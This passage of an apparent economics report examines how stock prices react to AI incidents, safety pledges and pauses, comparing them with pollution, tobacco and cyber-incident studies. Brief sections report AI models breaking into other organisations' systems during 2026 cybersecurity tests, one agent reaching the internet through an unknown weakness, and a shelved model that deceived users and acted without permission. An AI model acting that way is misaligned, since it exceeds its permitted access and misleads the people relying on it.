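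*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) reached the same conclusion from 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell 1.69% over the two days after the first report of an allegation, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova. In cases with data on penalties, fines and clean-up bills averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but the share price fell by an average of only 0.62%. Investors had probably expected part of the bill, since some cases were not reported in the newspaper until the company settled. When those cases were excluded, fines and clean-up bills explained all but about a fifth of the fall. That remainder, the estimate of reputational damage, was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

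A polluter's victims usually can't punish it themselves because they aren't its customers. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, fishermen downstream lose their catch, but the company's customers still get the same metal plating and have little reason to leave. Fraud is different because it hurts people the company needs. When the food company Beech-Nut sold coloured sugar water as apple juice for infants, parents could stop buying it. In earlier work, Karpoff and Lott attributed over 90% of what companies lose after a fraud to lost reputation.

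Share prices fell less after pollution in more recent data. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, confirmed the results of an earlier study and repeated it on later violations, again finding no significant reputational penalty. Average penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market values. The same could happen with AI developers, because a fine that would have hurt a company badly ten years ago is tiny for one worth $1 trillion.

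An AI developer can harm its customers or other people. If its chatbot gives paying customers wrong answers, they can cancel their subscriptions, so its share price may fall even if nobody sues. If someone uses the chatbot to defraud pensioners who don't subscribe to it, the share price should fall only if investors expect courts or regulators to make the developer pay, or expect customers to leave in sympathy with the victims.

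*Market Perceptions of ESG Reputational Risk in the US Pharmaceutical Industry* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,720 reported incidents at 116 drug companies between 2007 and 2023. Environmental incidents lowered share prices, while social incidents and governance failures had little effect. The rated severity of an incident made no clear difference. Companies with repeated incidents did worse, and larger companies' shares fell less. Prices began to fall before the recorded date of the news, so a study that measures from that date would miss part of the reaction.

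Akyildirim and colleagues cite a review of earlier event studies in which harmful environmental incidents lowered share prices by about 2% on average, with a median of 0.6%. A few disasters probably pull up the average. The paper also cites a broader analysis of about 33,000 news items, in which share prices fell by only about 0.1% on average after bad news.

### Lawsuits over cigarettes and other products

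Tobacco companies faced lawsuits large enough to threaten the whole industry. In *Litigation and the value of tobacco companies*, Sloan, Trogdon and Mathews (2005) found that bad news about these suits lowered returns on tobacco shares. But after the wave of litigation, tobacco shares moved less with the rest of the market, which may have lowered the companies' cost of equity (the return shareholders require) by at least 2.2%.

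Even if the reduction is 2.2% of the required return and not 2.2 percentage points, it matters. A required return of 9% would fall to about 8.8%, raising the price of the $25 share from the earlier example to about $26.30. A settlement can therefore restore some of the value the lawsuits destroyed.

The three economists attribute the drop in risk to the Master Settlement Agreement, the 1998 deal between the main cigarette companies and most American states. It raised costs for all the participating companies in an industry with few competitors. When all the large producers' costs rise at once, each can raise its prices without losing many customers to a cheaper rival, so smokers may have paid part of the cost of the settlement. If a court or regulator imposed similar costs on all the leading AI developers, they might also pass them on, unless customers could switch to cheaper models from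 companies that didn't face those costs.

A small company can also change the outlook for its larger rivals. Starting in 1996, Brooke Group, a tobacco company with a tiny share of the market, settled lawsuits against the whole industry. Dahiya and Yermack (1999) studied how this strategy created and destroyed value among the cigarette makers. An AI developer with little to lose might also settle early, making it harder for the others to keep fighting similar suits.

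Evidence on ordinary product liability suits is less clear. *The Effects of Product Liability Litigation on the Value of Firms* (Prince and Rubin, 2002) found that shareholders lost about as much as the highest estimate of the direct costs, so part of the loss may reflect damage to reputation. But *Using the event study methodology to measure the social costs of litigation* re-examined their data and found that generally only the most extreme events produced a significant reaction. Investors expect large companies to face lawsuits, and companies set money aside for them, so a routine suit gives investors little new information.

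### Failures of AI services

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), the broadest event study of AI failures, covers 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' share prices, and more recent ones had a larger effect. Small companies' share prices fell more than those of large companies. Failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

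Small companies' shares would fall more even if investors judged all companies by the same standard. A failure that costs $200 million takes 2% off a company worth $10 billion, but only 0.02% off one worth $1 trillion, which is far too little to detect in a share that ordinarily moves by 2% a day. The result therefore doesn't show that investors forgive large companies.

The order of the four types of failure fits the evidence from pollution and fraud. A customer notices when a product gives wrong answers and may stop paying for it. Unfair treatment often falls on someone who did not choose the product, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's software. But the types may also differ in how often victims sue and which companies are involved, so the order alone can't prove that lost customers are the reason.

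Companies' disclosures to investors follow a similar pattern. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings in the companies' SEC filings. The companies disclosed the relevant type of risk before or soon after the incident for 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media.

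In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warned in its filings of the type of risk in the first case but not in the second, although the second threatened the outlets' income. Even when companies warned of system failures, they mostly described the harm to themselves, through lawsuits, fines or lost revenue.

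Allmendinger and colleagues studied filings, not prices, so a missing warning does not prove that the share price failed to react. They cite research by Tianqi Jiang and others, which found that prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed that type of AI risk. Investors may have already lowered the price when they read the warning. But many warnings are generic, so another possible explanation is that companies that disclose more differ in other ways, such as being larger.

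The incident records also limit what event studies can show. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, about three-quarters involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI, which has no public share price, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Five companies accounted for 76% of the incidents matched to filings. An average over hundreds of incidents may therefore mostly reflect a few very large companies.

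Dates are another problem. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, the only usable date was the one a database gave for the incident, which may not be the day investors first heard the news.

*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) used regulators' websites to identify 20 trading errors caused by AI systems, none of which appeared in four well-known incident databases. It then used them to generate 2,999 artificial records, which may help to test software but add no new evidence on how investors react to a real failure.

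Share prices can fall after AI news for reasons other than worry about harm. Keil, Martin and Schiereck, in *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, studied 526 AI announcements by large European companies between 2015 and 2024 and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.176% over three days. Investors may have thought the projects would cost more than they earned. A study of AI failures should therefore check whether share prices fall more after failures than after ordinary AI announcements.

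### The 21% loss at five financial firms

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a far larger effect. Five American banks and financial firms had an average short-term loss of 21.04% after AI incidents, more than 12 times the fall after a first allegation of pollution. A similar loss would have taken about $230 billion off Anthropic's value at the offer price.

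Five firms are too few to support such an estimate, because one collapse can produce a large average loss even if most firms barely suffer. In a hypothetical case where four firms lost 1.3% each and the fifth lost everything, the average loss would be 21.04%.

The usual statistical test leads to the same conclusion. With five independent observations, the 95% margin of error around the average is 2.78 × s/√5, where s is the standard deviation of the five losses. If s were 25 percentage points, the margin would be 31 points, so the true average could be anywhere from a loss of 52% to a gain of 10%. The average would differ significantly from zero only if s were below about 17 points.

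An incident's effect on the share price is also hard to separate from that of the firm's other troubles. Durongkadej and colleagues found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and lower cash flow than firms without them. The incidents may have caused some of this, but a struggling firm may also be more likely to use badly tested software, and its shares may be falling anyway. Researchers are also more likely to hear of an AI failure if the company's shares collapsed afterwards.

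The study's estimated loss for the rest of the financial industry is much smaller, at 0.13% over three days. This figure is a better guide to how far worry about one firm's AI might spread, though other market news could explain a loss this small.

### How a $277 billion loss became uncertain

Research on cyber incidents has much more data but still has problems. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) used news headlines to find incidents at 119 listed North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Abnormal returns averaged −0.89% over the three days around each report, and the combined loss in market value was $277 billion, or about $25 billion a year.

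The result was highly statistically significant under the standard test, which assumes that event days are no more volatile than other days and that companies' abnormal returns are uncorrelated. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, the newer version of the study by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, explains why both assumptions are doubtful. After correcting for higher volatility and correlated returns, the researchers found no statistically significant effect across all the incidents combined.

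The first correction allows for event-induced variance, the extra volatility on days when there is news. Suppose a company's abnormal return over three days normally has a standard deviation of 4%. With 100 independent incidents, the standard error of the average is 4%/√100, or 0.4%, so a fall of 0.89% looks significant at 2.2 standard errors. If the standard deviation rises to 6% around the incidents, the standard error is 0.6%. The same fall is then only about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. (These figures are invented, apart from the 0.89%.)

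The second correction allows for companies whose shares move together. If the average correlation between their abnormal returns is r, the standard error of an average over N incidents becomes

SE = (σ/√N) × √(1 + (N − 1)r)

where σ is the standard deviation for one incident. With 100 incidents, even a correlation of 0.05 makes the standard error 2.4 times as large. In the example, it rises from 0.4% to nearly 1%, and the fall of 0.89% is again indistinguishable from zero. The 100 incidents contain about as much information as 17 unrelated ones.

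Two problems are especially likely to affect studies of how share prices respond to AI failures. News about AI often makes prices jump in either direction. The same few companies also appear again and again, and their shares rise and fall together because they depend on the same hopes about AI. A study that doesn't correct for these problems probably overstates how certain its results are.

Even with the corrections, cyber incidents may still harm shareholders. The estimated average effect on share prices is still −0.89%, and the true loss could be larger or smaller than $277 billion. Data breaches lowered share prices by 1.3% on average, or about $1.9 billion per breach, and incidents at health companies lowered them by about 5.2%. Ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, had no clear effect.

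A data breach exposes customers' private information, so it can lead to both lawsuits and lost customers. But Maréchal and colleagues also looked for differences by industry, year, company characteristics and news source. Even when no real differences exist, on average one comparison in 20 will pass the usual 5% test by chance. The result for health companies therefore needs confirmation, but the result for data breaches is more believable because an earlier study by other researchers also found that breaches of confidential data did the most damage.

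### When the whole industry moves

An accident at one developer may also change the value of its competitors. In Prince and Rubin's study, a lawsuit against one carmaker lowered the value of others, while a lawsuit against one drug company raised the value of its rivals. Investors may think a defect in one car means that similar cars have it too, while patients who stop taking one drug may switch to another. After an AI accident, customers might move to a safer developer, which would help that rival, or governments might restrict all developers, which would hurt rivals too.

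Abnormal returns are harder to measure when news about one company also moves its rivals' shares. Researchers often estimate a share's normal return from an index of companies in the same industry. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, warn that the news may also move the index. When the chip maker Intel announced delays in 2020, for example, its shares fell and those of its rival AMD rose. An index that included AMD would have made Intel's fall look worse than it was.

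An event study can also understate investors' reaction, and this error matters more for AI safety. Suppose a developer's share price normally moves 1.2% for every 1% move in an index of AI companies. An accident makes investors fear strict regulation, and the index falls 3% while the developer falls 4%. The developer's normal return would be 1.2 × (−3%), or −3.6%, so its abnormal return is only −0.4%. Investors reacted strongly to the accident, but nearly all of the developer's fall is counted as part of the industry's movement.

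A researcher can leave competitors out of the index or compare the share with the whole market. Neither fully solves the problem, because the largest AI companies make up a noticeable part of the market. An accident serious enough to frighten investors about AI in general could therefore be one of the hardest to detect this way.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares then, so their disclosures could affect share prices only indirectly, and that effect would be weak. For example, Alphabet owned about 9% of Anthropic. At the later offer price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Alphabet about $10 billion, or 0.25% of Alphabet's value, assuming it was worth $4 trillion.

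Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Reuters attributed the incidents at Meta and Anthropic to configuration errors, while OpenAI's agent had exploited an unknown weakness to reach the internet.

Even a precise abnormal return for Meta on that day would be hard to interpret. Investors already knew about the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, so they may have suspected that other developers had the same problem, and Meta's price could already have fallen when its rivals made their disclosures. Adding up Meta's abnormal returns on all the disclosure dates would be a more informative test, although each extra day would also add the effects of unrelated news.

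*Correct Use of Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, a guide by EventStudyTools, explains that very large daily moves in a single company's shares are more common than the standard test assumes. A researcher can avoid that assumption by comparing the abnormal return on the event day with the share's own past abnormal returns. For example, it would count as unusually low at the 5% level if it were among the worst 12 or so of the previous 250 trading days. But this doesn't remove the effect of other news, and in August Meta also agreed to its settlement over children's safety.

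Investors are very unlikely to have expected the hacked company's claim for damages to matter much to a company of Meta's size. A large fall in Meta's share price would have made sense only if they thought the incident would drive away customers, delay new models or bring tighter regulation.

Meta's shares have fallen much more in periods without any such incident. In March 2026 they lost 12% in five trading days, according to Invezz's *Meta stock selloff continues, but a bigger risk looms* (2026). The article mentioned concern about up to $135 billion of capital spending that year and reports that Meta's newest model was late. The 12% is not adjusted for the wider market, which may account for some of the fall. A model delay can worry shareholders by itself, which gives managers a reason not to hold a model back for more testing.

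Alphabet's shares dropped sharply in February 2023 after Google's chatbot, Bard, made a factual mistake in an advertisement. The mistake hurt almost nobody, but investors worried that Google was falling behind in a market that threatened its search business. They were judging the quality of its product rather than penalising it for harm.

An AI product that works well can also move competitors' share prices. In February 2026 Anthropic released a tool for legal work such as reviewing documents, and shares in the legal publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell. Johannesson and colleagues interpret this as investors reassessing the companies' prospects against a new competitor. Investors could easily see how the tool might take these publishers' customers. They would find it much harder to estimate the cost to a developer of a hacked test target, which may be close to nothing.

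Anthropic's listing will make the next incident easier to study. But if its shares are as volatile as those in the earlier example, a fall of less than about 4%, or $44 billion at the offer price, would be hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Damages from an incident like those of 2026 would be unlikely to reach that amount. The price would fall that far only if investors expected Anthropic to lose many customers or face restrictions on its models as a result.

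## How share prices respond to safety pledges, pauses and reassurance campaigns

AI developers often promise to be careful, and in 2026 some stopped training or held back a model. If a developer's share price rose when it made a sincere promise and fell when it broke one, managers would have a reason to keep their promises. But investors care about how a promise affects profits, and a promise can raise profits without making anyone safer.

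### When a promise should raise the price

A safety pledge should raise a share price if investors expect it to save the company more than it costs. It can save money by preventing lawsuits, keeping customers or making strict regulation less likely. Most of the cost comes from extra testing and delayed sales.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion promises to test each new model for longer (all figures are invented). Keeping the promise would cost $4 billion in delayed profits (C). It would save $1 billion in expected damages (L) and $1.5 billion in lost business (B). The promise also reassures lawmakers, which lowers the expected cost of regulation by $3 billion (R). If investors put the probability that the company keeps its promise at q, its value changes by

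ΔV = R + q(L + B − C)

In this example, a developer wins lighter regulation by promising to run safety tests. If investors are certain it will keep the promise, its market value rises by $1.5 billion. If they are certain it will break the promise, its value rises by twice as much, $3 billion, because it gets the lighter regulation without paying for the tests. The empty promise raises the price more only if lawmakers are easier to persuade than investors, and the example leaves out the harsher law that might follow if the developer were caught. Still, a price rise after a pledge may mean that investors expect safer products, or only that they expect fewer rules. Both gains are 0.3% of the company's value or less, which is too small to detect in one company's share price.

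Investors should give more weight to a promise the more it would cost the developer to break it. The developer in the earlier example could gain $1 billion by releasing a model early. If it has only said that it takes safety seriously, it loses little by going ahead. But it will wait if its contracts oblige it to refund customers $1.5 billion for releasing the model without an outside tester's approval.

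A pause is more convincing than a statement because the developer gives something up immediately. But it also signals to investors that something went wrong. If the share price falls, investors may be reacting to the delay or to the news that the model is faulty.

### Cigarette makers from 1950 to 1965

The tobacco industry ran one of the best-known reassurance campaigns. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, and a 1953 experiment showed that tar from cigarette smoke could cause cancer in laboratory animals. On 4 January 1954, 14 tobacco companies and trade associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that called the danger a "theory". According to *TIRC Announced*, it ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans. The industry also set up a body to study smoking and health.

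*The industry effects of information and regulation in the cigarette market* (Scheraga and Calfee, 1996) examines how the shares of the major cigarette sellers performed during six periods between 1950 and 1965.

| Episode | Effect on the value of cigarette companies |
| --- | --- |
| The "cancer scare" of 1950 | Fell |
| Health-themed "fear advertising" in 1953–54 | Fell |
| The end of fear advertising, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines against it | Recovered, with large companies favoured over small ones |
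| The ban on tar and nicotine advertising that the FTC arranged | Recovered, with large companies favoured over small ones |
| The 1962 report by Britain's Royal College of Physicians | Fell |
| The US Surgeon General's report of 1964 and the labelling laws that followed | No significant effect |

Scheraga and Calfee give no separate result for the Frank Statement, which came out in the middle of the fear advertising, so their study doesn't show whether the statement reassured investors. Cigarette shares had already fallen sharply by November 1953, so any rise in January could have been a rebound. Smokers don't seem to have been reassured straight away. Cigarette sales per person fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954, according to Calfee's 1985 working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission.

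The companies themselves caused some of that fall. Smaller ones sold new filter cigarettes by hinting that other brands were dangerous, and Philip Morris claimed that its brand "takes the fear out of smoking". In *The Ghost of Cigarette Advertising Past* (1986), Calfee explains why they did this even though it frightened smokers away from cigarettes altogether. If a company has a market share of m and the advertising shrinks the whole market by a fraction d, the company sells more than before only if its market share rises by more than

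m × d/(1 − d)

Lorillard had 6% of the market. Even if fear advertising caused the whole 8.9% drop in sales over the two years, Lorillard needed to gain only 0.6 percentage points of market share to make up for its lost sales. A company with 30% would have needed 2.9 points. All four smaller companies used fear advertising, while the two largest, with a combined 59% of the market, avoided it.

In the autumn of 1954 the FTC circulated guidelines that barred cigarette advertisements from mentioning throats, lungs or doctors. Within about a year the advertisements were all about taste and pleasure, and sales rebounded. The FTC intervened again a few years later, after companies began to compete over whose cigarettes had the least tar. Average tar and nicotine levels dropped by nearly 40% between mid-1957 and the end of 1959. Early in 1960 the FTC announced that the companies had agreed to stop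 making claims about tar, and levels almost stopped falling.

Cigarette shares recovered when the companies stopped talking about the dangers of smoking. The silence left smokers with less information and the companies with less reason to reduce tar. AI developers are in a similar position. A developer that advertises itself as the careful choice also reminds customers that AI can be dangerous, which hurts its larger rivals most. If the developers all agreed to stop comparing their safety records, their shares might well rise, but the public would be worse off.

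A company that breaks with its industry can also lower its rivals' share prices. When Brooke Group first settled smoking lawsuits in 1996, its shares beat the market by nearly 20% over two days, while other tobacco companies lost more than $7 billion in value.

The 1964 result makes sense because the Surgeon General's report, though far more famous than the British one, reached essentially the same conclusions two years later, so investors had little to learn from it. According to the John Locke Foundation, a think tank in North Carolina, R.J. Reynolds shares gained 25 cents to close at $42.75 after the report came out, and shares in the other four companies it lists barely moved. *The Wall Street Journal* attributed this to investors' belief that the report would not have much effect on smoking. Investors were roughly right, since sales per person fell 3.5% that year and then rebounded.

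Wooster and Gallet (2005) did find significant abnormal returns on 23 dates when important regulatory news came out between 1964 and 1971. They estimated the tobacco industry's total losses from antismoking policies at about $1.5 billion. Both studies can be right if the measures taken after 1965, such as the ban on television advertising, caused most of the losses.

### BP's green advertising

Reassurance may also work like insurance, by protecting a company after an accident. Between 2000 and 2008, the oil company BP advertised itself as "Beyond Petroleum". By 2008, a third of respondents in one survey considered BP a green brand. In April 2010, one of its wells in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and leaked about 206 million gallons of oil. An official commission traced the blowout to mistakes by BP and its contractors, and found that many of their risky decisions had saved them time and money.

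*Advertising and Environmental Stewardship* (Barrage, Chyn and Hastings, 2020) compared BP's petrol stations with similar stations selling other brands after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In the month after the spill, BP's prices fell by 2.9 cents a gallon relative to the others, and its sales to drivers with company fuel cards fell 4.2%. That price drop equalled up to 18% of a typical station's profit margin. The gap later narrowed, and it averaged 1.1 cents over the whole period from May to September.

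BP's prices fell less in cities where it had advertised more. This protective effect remained when the researchers accounted for the possibility that BP had advertised most where drivers already liked it. To do this, they used the number of elections each city had held during BP's campaign. Political advertisements crowd out others, so cities with many elections saw fewer of BP's for reasons unrelated to local drivers. The effect was strongest in places with many hybrid cars and supporters of environmental groups, where one might have expected people to be angriest.

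Barrage and colleagues suggest that the advertising persuaded drivers that the spill was bad luck rather than carelessness. If so, advertising can replace safety. For example, suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening and would cost a developer $5 billion in lost customers. Tests that halve the chance are worth $250 million to the developer, so it would pay $200 million for them. If advertising has already cut the possible loss to $2 billion, the same tests are worth only $100 million and the developer would skip them. (These figures are invented.)

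The study measured customers' behavior, not BP's share price. Investors value a company lower after an accident partly because they expect it to lose business, so keeping customers should support the share price too. But BP also agreed to pay $4 billion to settle the criminal case alone, and customer loyalty couldn't reduce that amount. Advertising would protect an AI developer's share price best if investors feared cancelled subscriptions more than lawsuits.

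### Campaigns against companies

Campaigners try to undo this kind of reassurance by publicising what companies do wrong. *The Impact of NGO Campaigning on Firms' Stock Performance* (Sinha, 2019) covers 7,729 occasions between 2010 and 2015 when campaign groups targeted one of 405 listed American companies. Abnormal returns averaged −0.091% over the 11 days around each occasion, equivalent to a loss of about $900 million for a company worth $1 trillion.

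Even this small effect is doubtful. It was significant only at the 10% level, and it disappeared in windows of seven days or fewer. Sinha chose the 11-day window after looking at how returns behaved around the events, which makes it easier to find an effect by chance. His test also doesn't account for companies' shares moving together, which was one of the problems with the first study of cyber incidents.

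Environmental campaigns were more effective, lowering share prices by an average of 0.26%, a result significant at the 1% level. Campaigns on other subjects, such as child labour, had no significant effect. Small local groups moved prices more than large international ones. Companies that sell mainly to consumers lost less than those further up the supply chain, possibly because investors expected them to give in and fix the problem. A campaign about AI safety would be more like the non-environmental ones, so there is little reason to expect it to move a developer's share price unless it also revealed new facts.

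Some groups in Sinha's data praised companies instead of criticising them. Praise on environmental matters left share prices roughly unchanged, while criticism lowered them. If investors treat AI developers the same way, a developer's share price probably won't rise much when campaigners praise it.

### What AI developers' pledges did to share prices

No published event study seems to have measured how investors responded to any of AI developers' main pledges or pauses. The table shows why such a study would be difficult.

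| Date | Event | Shares that might have moved | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | Alphabet and Microsoft reported earnings two trading days later |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI says it paused some training for two weeks | SoftBank, Microsoft | It announced new security rules at the same time |
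| 12 September 2026 | Dario Amodei's essay calls for slower development | SpaceX, Alphabet, Amazon | Markets were closed for the weekend, and other leaders had responded by Monday |
| September 2026 | Meta says it delayed a model over safety concerns | Meta | The delay had begun before investors heard the reason |
| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | SoftBank, Microsoft | The White House accord came the next day |
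| 29 September 2026 | Developers sign a voluntary White House accord | Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX | OpenAI had shelved its model the day before |
| 19 November 2026 | Amodei pledges not to bend to business pressure | Anthropic | The shares had no earlier price |

The commitments of 2023 were easy to make because the companies set no penalty for breaking them. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models tested before release. If their shares had risen, the reason might have been that investors liked the tests, or that they were relieved the government had asked for promises instead of passing a law. The same is true of the accord of September 2026.

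The effects of the late-September news are especially hard to separate. OpenAI also paused training of its latest models around Friday 25 September, so that pause, the shelved model and the accord fell on three consecutive trading days. A three-day window around any one of them includes at least one of the others.

Amodei's essay asked the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea, as CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* recounts. If SpaceX's shares had risen the following Monday, the reason might have been that investors expected safer AI, a lower chance of regulation, or a less expensive race. Cigarette makers' shares recovered when the companies all stopped fighting over health at the same time, and a joint slowdown could help AI developers in the same way.

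Anthropic's shares began trading too late to react to any of this. After trading began, Amodei published a message promising to take as long as necessary to make sure the company's AI systems are safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times. The shares closed that day well below their first trade. The drop is weak evidence that the pledge put investors off, because the whole market was falling, newly listed shares often swing widely on their first day, and buyers had seen similar language in the prospectus.

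The pledge is somewhat more believable because outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, but that also means they can't make the founders keep it. Amodei did not name a penalty, a deadline or an outside judge, and Anthropic must pay for most of its computing power even if it pauses. The pledge will really be tested when a rival releases a better model and Anthropic's own next model is not quite ready.

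### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's pauses cost it money, but probably too little to show up in its backers' share prices. If the August pause had delayed all of OpenAI's future profits by two weeks, it would have lowered the company's value by about 0.33% at a 9% cost of capital, or about $4 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking in December. The actual cost was probably lower, because OpenAI paused only part of its training and kept selling its existing products. It could have been higher if customers had left for rivals during the pause.

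SoftBank owns about 13% of OpenAI, so its portion of a $4 billion loss would be a little over $500 million. For an investor worth $150 billion (an invented figure), that is a fall of less than 0.4%. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 16.58% on 20 November, during a broad drop in Asian technology shares, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble* (2026). The effect of a two-week pause would be too small to detect in a share price that moves this much.

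Permanent safeguards could cost shareholders far more than a short pause. OpenAI said its new rules would add an average of 20% to the computing power needed for some parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If those parts cost $5 billion a year (again an invented figure), the extra cost is $1 billion a year. If that cost grows by 5% a year forever and investors require a 9% return, the formula from the first section implies that the company's value falls by $25 billion. Shareholders should still welcome the safeguards if they prevent larger losses. They would break even if the safeguards removed a 1-in-200 chance each year of an accident costing the company $200 billion, assuming this expected loss would also have grown by 5% a year.

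Backers' shares do react when OpenAI's growth is in doubt. After news in April 2026 that OpenAI had missed commercial targets, SoftBank fell by as much as 11%, the Star-Telegram reported. Oracle, which has a $300 billion computing agreement with OpenAI, lost more than 4%, and several chip makers fell too. These figures aren't adjusted for wider market moves, so they overstate the effect of the news if investors were also selling AI shares for other reasons. But the falls suggest that investors would also react to a pause if they thought it would slow OpenAI's growth for years.

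### Whether markets punish caution

There is no direct evidence that investors punish AI developers for being careful. Investors do dislike slow growth, and when Meta's shares fell in March 2026, their worries included reports that its newest model was late. A delay for safety reasons has some of the same drawbacks as any other delay, but it might have an advantage if investors think it prevents a worse loss later.

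Investors may also doubt a developer that says it delayed a model for safety, because safety is a more flattering explanation than having built a weak model. In an invented example, a delay for extra testing should lower the share price by 1%, while a delay because the model is far behind its rivals should lower it by 6%. If investors think there is a 40% chance that the company is hiding a weak model, the price falls by 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6%, or 3%. An honest developer's shares then fall three times as far as they should, because other companies might use safety as an excuse. The developer could avoid most of the extra fall by letting an outside tester confirm the reason for the delay.

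OpenAI gave fairly specific reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said the model fell short in tests of whether it follows people's intentions. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that CNA carried, the model deceived users more than its predecessor and carried out tasks without asking permission. These details make it harder to dismiss the decision as an excuse. They also give investors new reasons to worry about OpenAI's next models, so disclosing the reasons for a pause could lower a company's value even if the pause was sensible.

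A fall in a company's share price after a pause doesn't show that investors wanted it to go ahead. Suppose the company discovers a fault in a model, and releasing the model on time would bring an expected loss of $5 billion from accidents, while waiting would cost $3 billion. When it announces both the fault and the delay, its value falls by $3 billion, although waiting saved shareholders an expected $2 billion. Managers who watch only the share price could wrongly conclude that the delay hurt shareholders. They might also decide to look less hard for faults, which would be worse.

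### When safety claims are false

Investors would have more reason to trust safety statements if companies were penalized for making false ones. Barrage and colleagues cite research by Rao and Wang (2017), who found that companies earned significant revenue from false health claims. When the FTC ordered the companies to stop, demand fell sharply among new customers but much less among existing ones, so a company could keep part of what it had gained by misleading people.

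The FTC has already brought a case over a safety claim about AI. In November 2024 it accused Evolv, a listed company that sells AI weapons scanners to schools, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. Evolv settled, and some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. Evolv's share price is a poor guide to what the case cost the company, which had disclosed accounting problems only weeks before.

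It is easier to prove that a weapons scanner misses knives than that an AI developer was not careful enough. A claim that a model passed a particular test can be proved false, but "We will take as long as necessary" is so vague that a court might well treat it as a statement of good intentions. Developers can therefore reduce their legal risk by making vaguer promises, but investors need specific promises to tell careful companies from careless ones.

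Regulators can also make matters worse by being too strict about evidence. The FTC stopped cigarette companies from advertising low tar partly by demanding proof of health benefits, which would have taken many years to gather. If regulators demanded proof that one AI model is less likely than another to cause a disaster, developers might stop publishing comparisons. Independent evaluations are more promising. Barrage and colleagues cite restaurant hygiene ratings as a case where they worked.

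Now that Anthropic is listed, its shareholders can also sue if its safety statements mislead them and they lose money when the truth comes out. This gives the company a reason to be accurate, but the damages go to shareholders. If a model it had wrongly described as safe hurt other people without lowering the share price, shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

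## Whether exposure to AI risk is priced across the stock market

A risk premium for AI would raise developers' cost of capital. But diversified investors have reason to demand one only for events that would hurt hundreds of companies at once, such as a run of AI accidents or new laws. Researchers call such a risk "priced" if shares that are more exposed to it earn different returns on average. Event studies are badly suited to testing for this because they cover a few days, while a risk premium builds up in small amounts over years.

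### How to test for a risk premium

AI risk has no market price, so researchers usually measure it by counting news about it. Investors already expect some of this news, so the researchers subtract a forecast from each day's count and keep the surprise, S. They then use daily returns to estimate how strongly each share responds:

R = a + b × S + (effects of the market and other known influences) + noise

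R is the share's return above that of a safe asset, and b is its sensitivity to the news.

Finally, the researchers check whether sensitive shares later earn different returns. Each month they rank all shares by b, buy the fifth with the highest values and sell short (borrow and sell) the fifth with the lowest. The alpha of this combination is its average return after removing what the known influences explain. An alpha clearly different from zero suggests a risk premium.

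The alpha should also have the right sign, which depends on whether S measures bad news or good news. If S measures bad news, shares with a high b rise when the bad news arrives. Investors should accept a lower return on these shares because they work like insurance, so the alpha should be negative. If S measures good news, shares with a high b do badly when the good news fails to come. Investors should want a higher return for holding them, so the alpha should be positive.

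### From newspaper articles to four kinds of AI risk

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) applies this test to different kinds of AI risk. Of 387,051 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025, 7,787 contained both an AI word, such as "chatbot", and a risk word, such as "danger". Their share of the newspaper's articles rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

A statistical model sorted the articles into 18 topics by finding words that tend to appear together. Shen then reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each topic, with an OpenAI model as a second reader, and kept the 14 topics in which at least five of the 20 discussed harm from AI.

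The labels came from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks into seven domains. Software compared each topic's 50 leading words with the repository's definitions and divided the topic among the domains it most resembled. Four domains received some weight: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. There was no factor to test for the other three, which received no weight: discrimination and toxicity, human–computer interaction, and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

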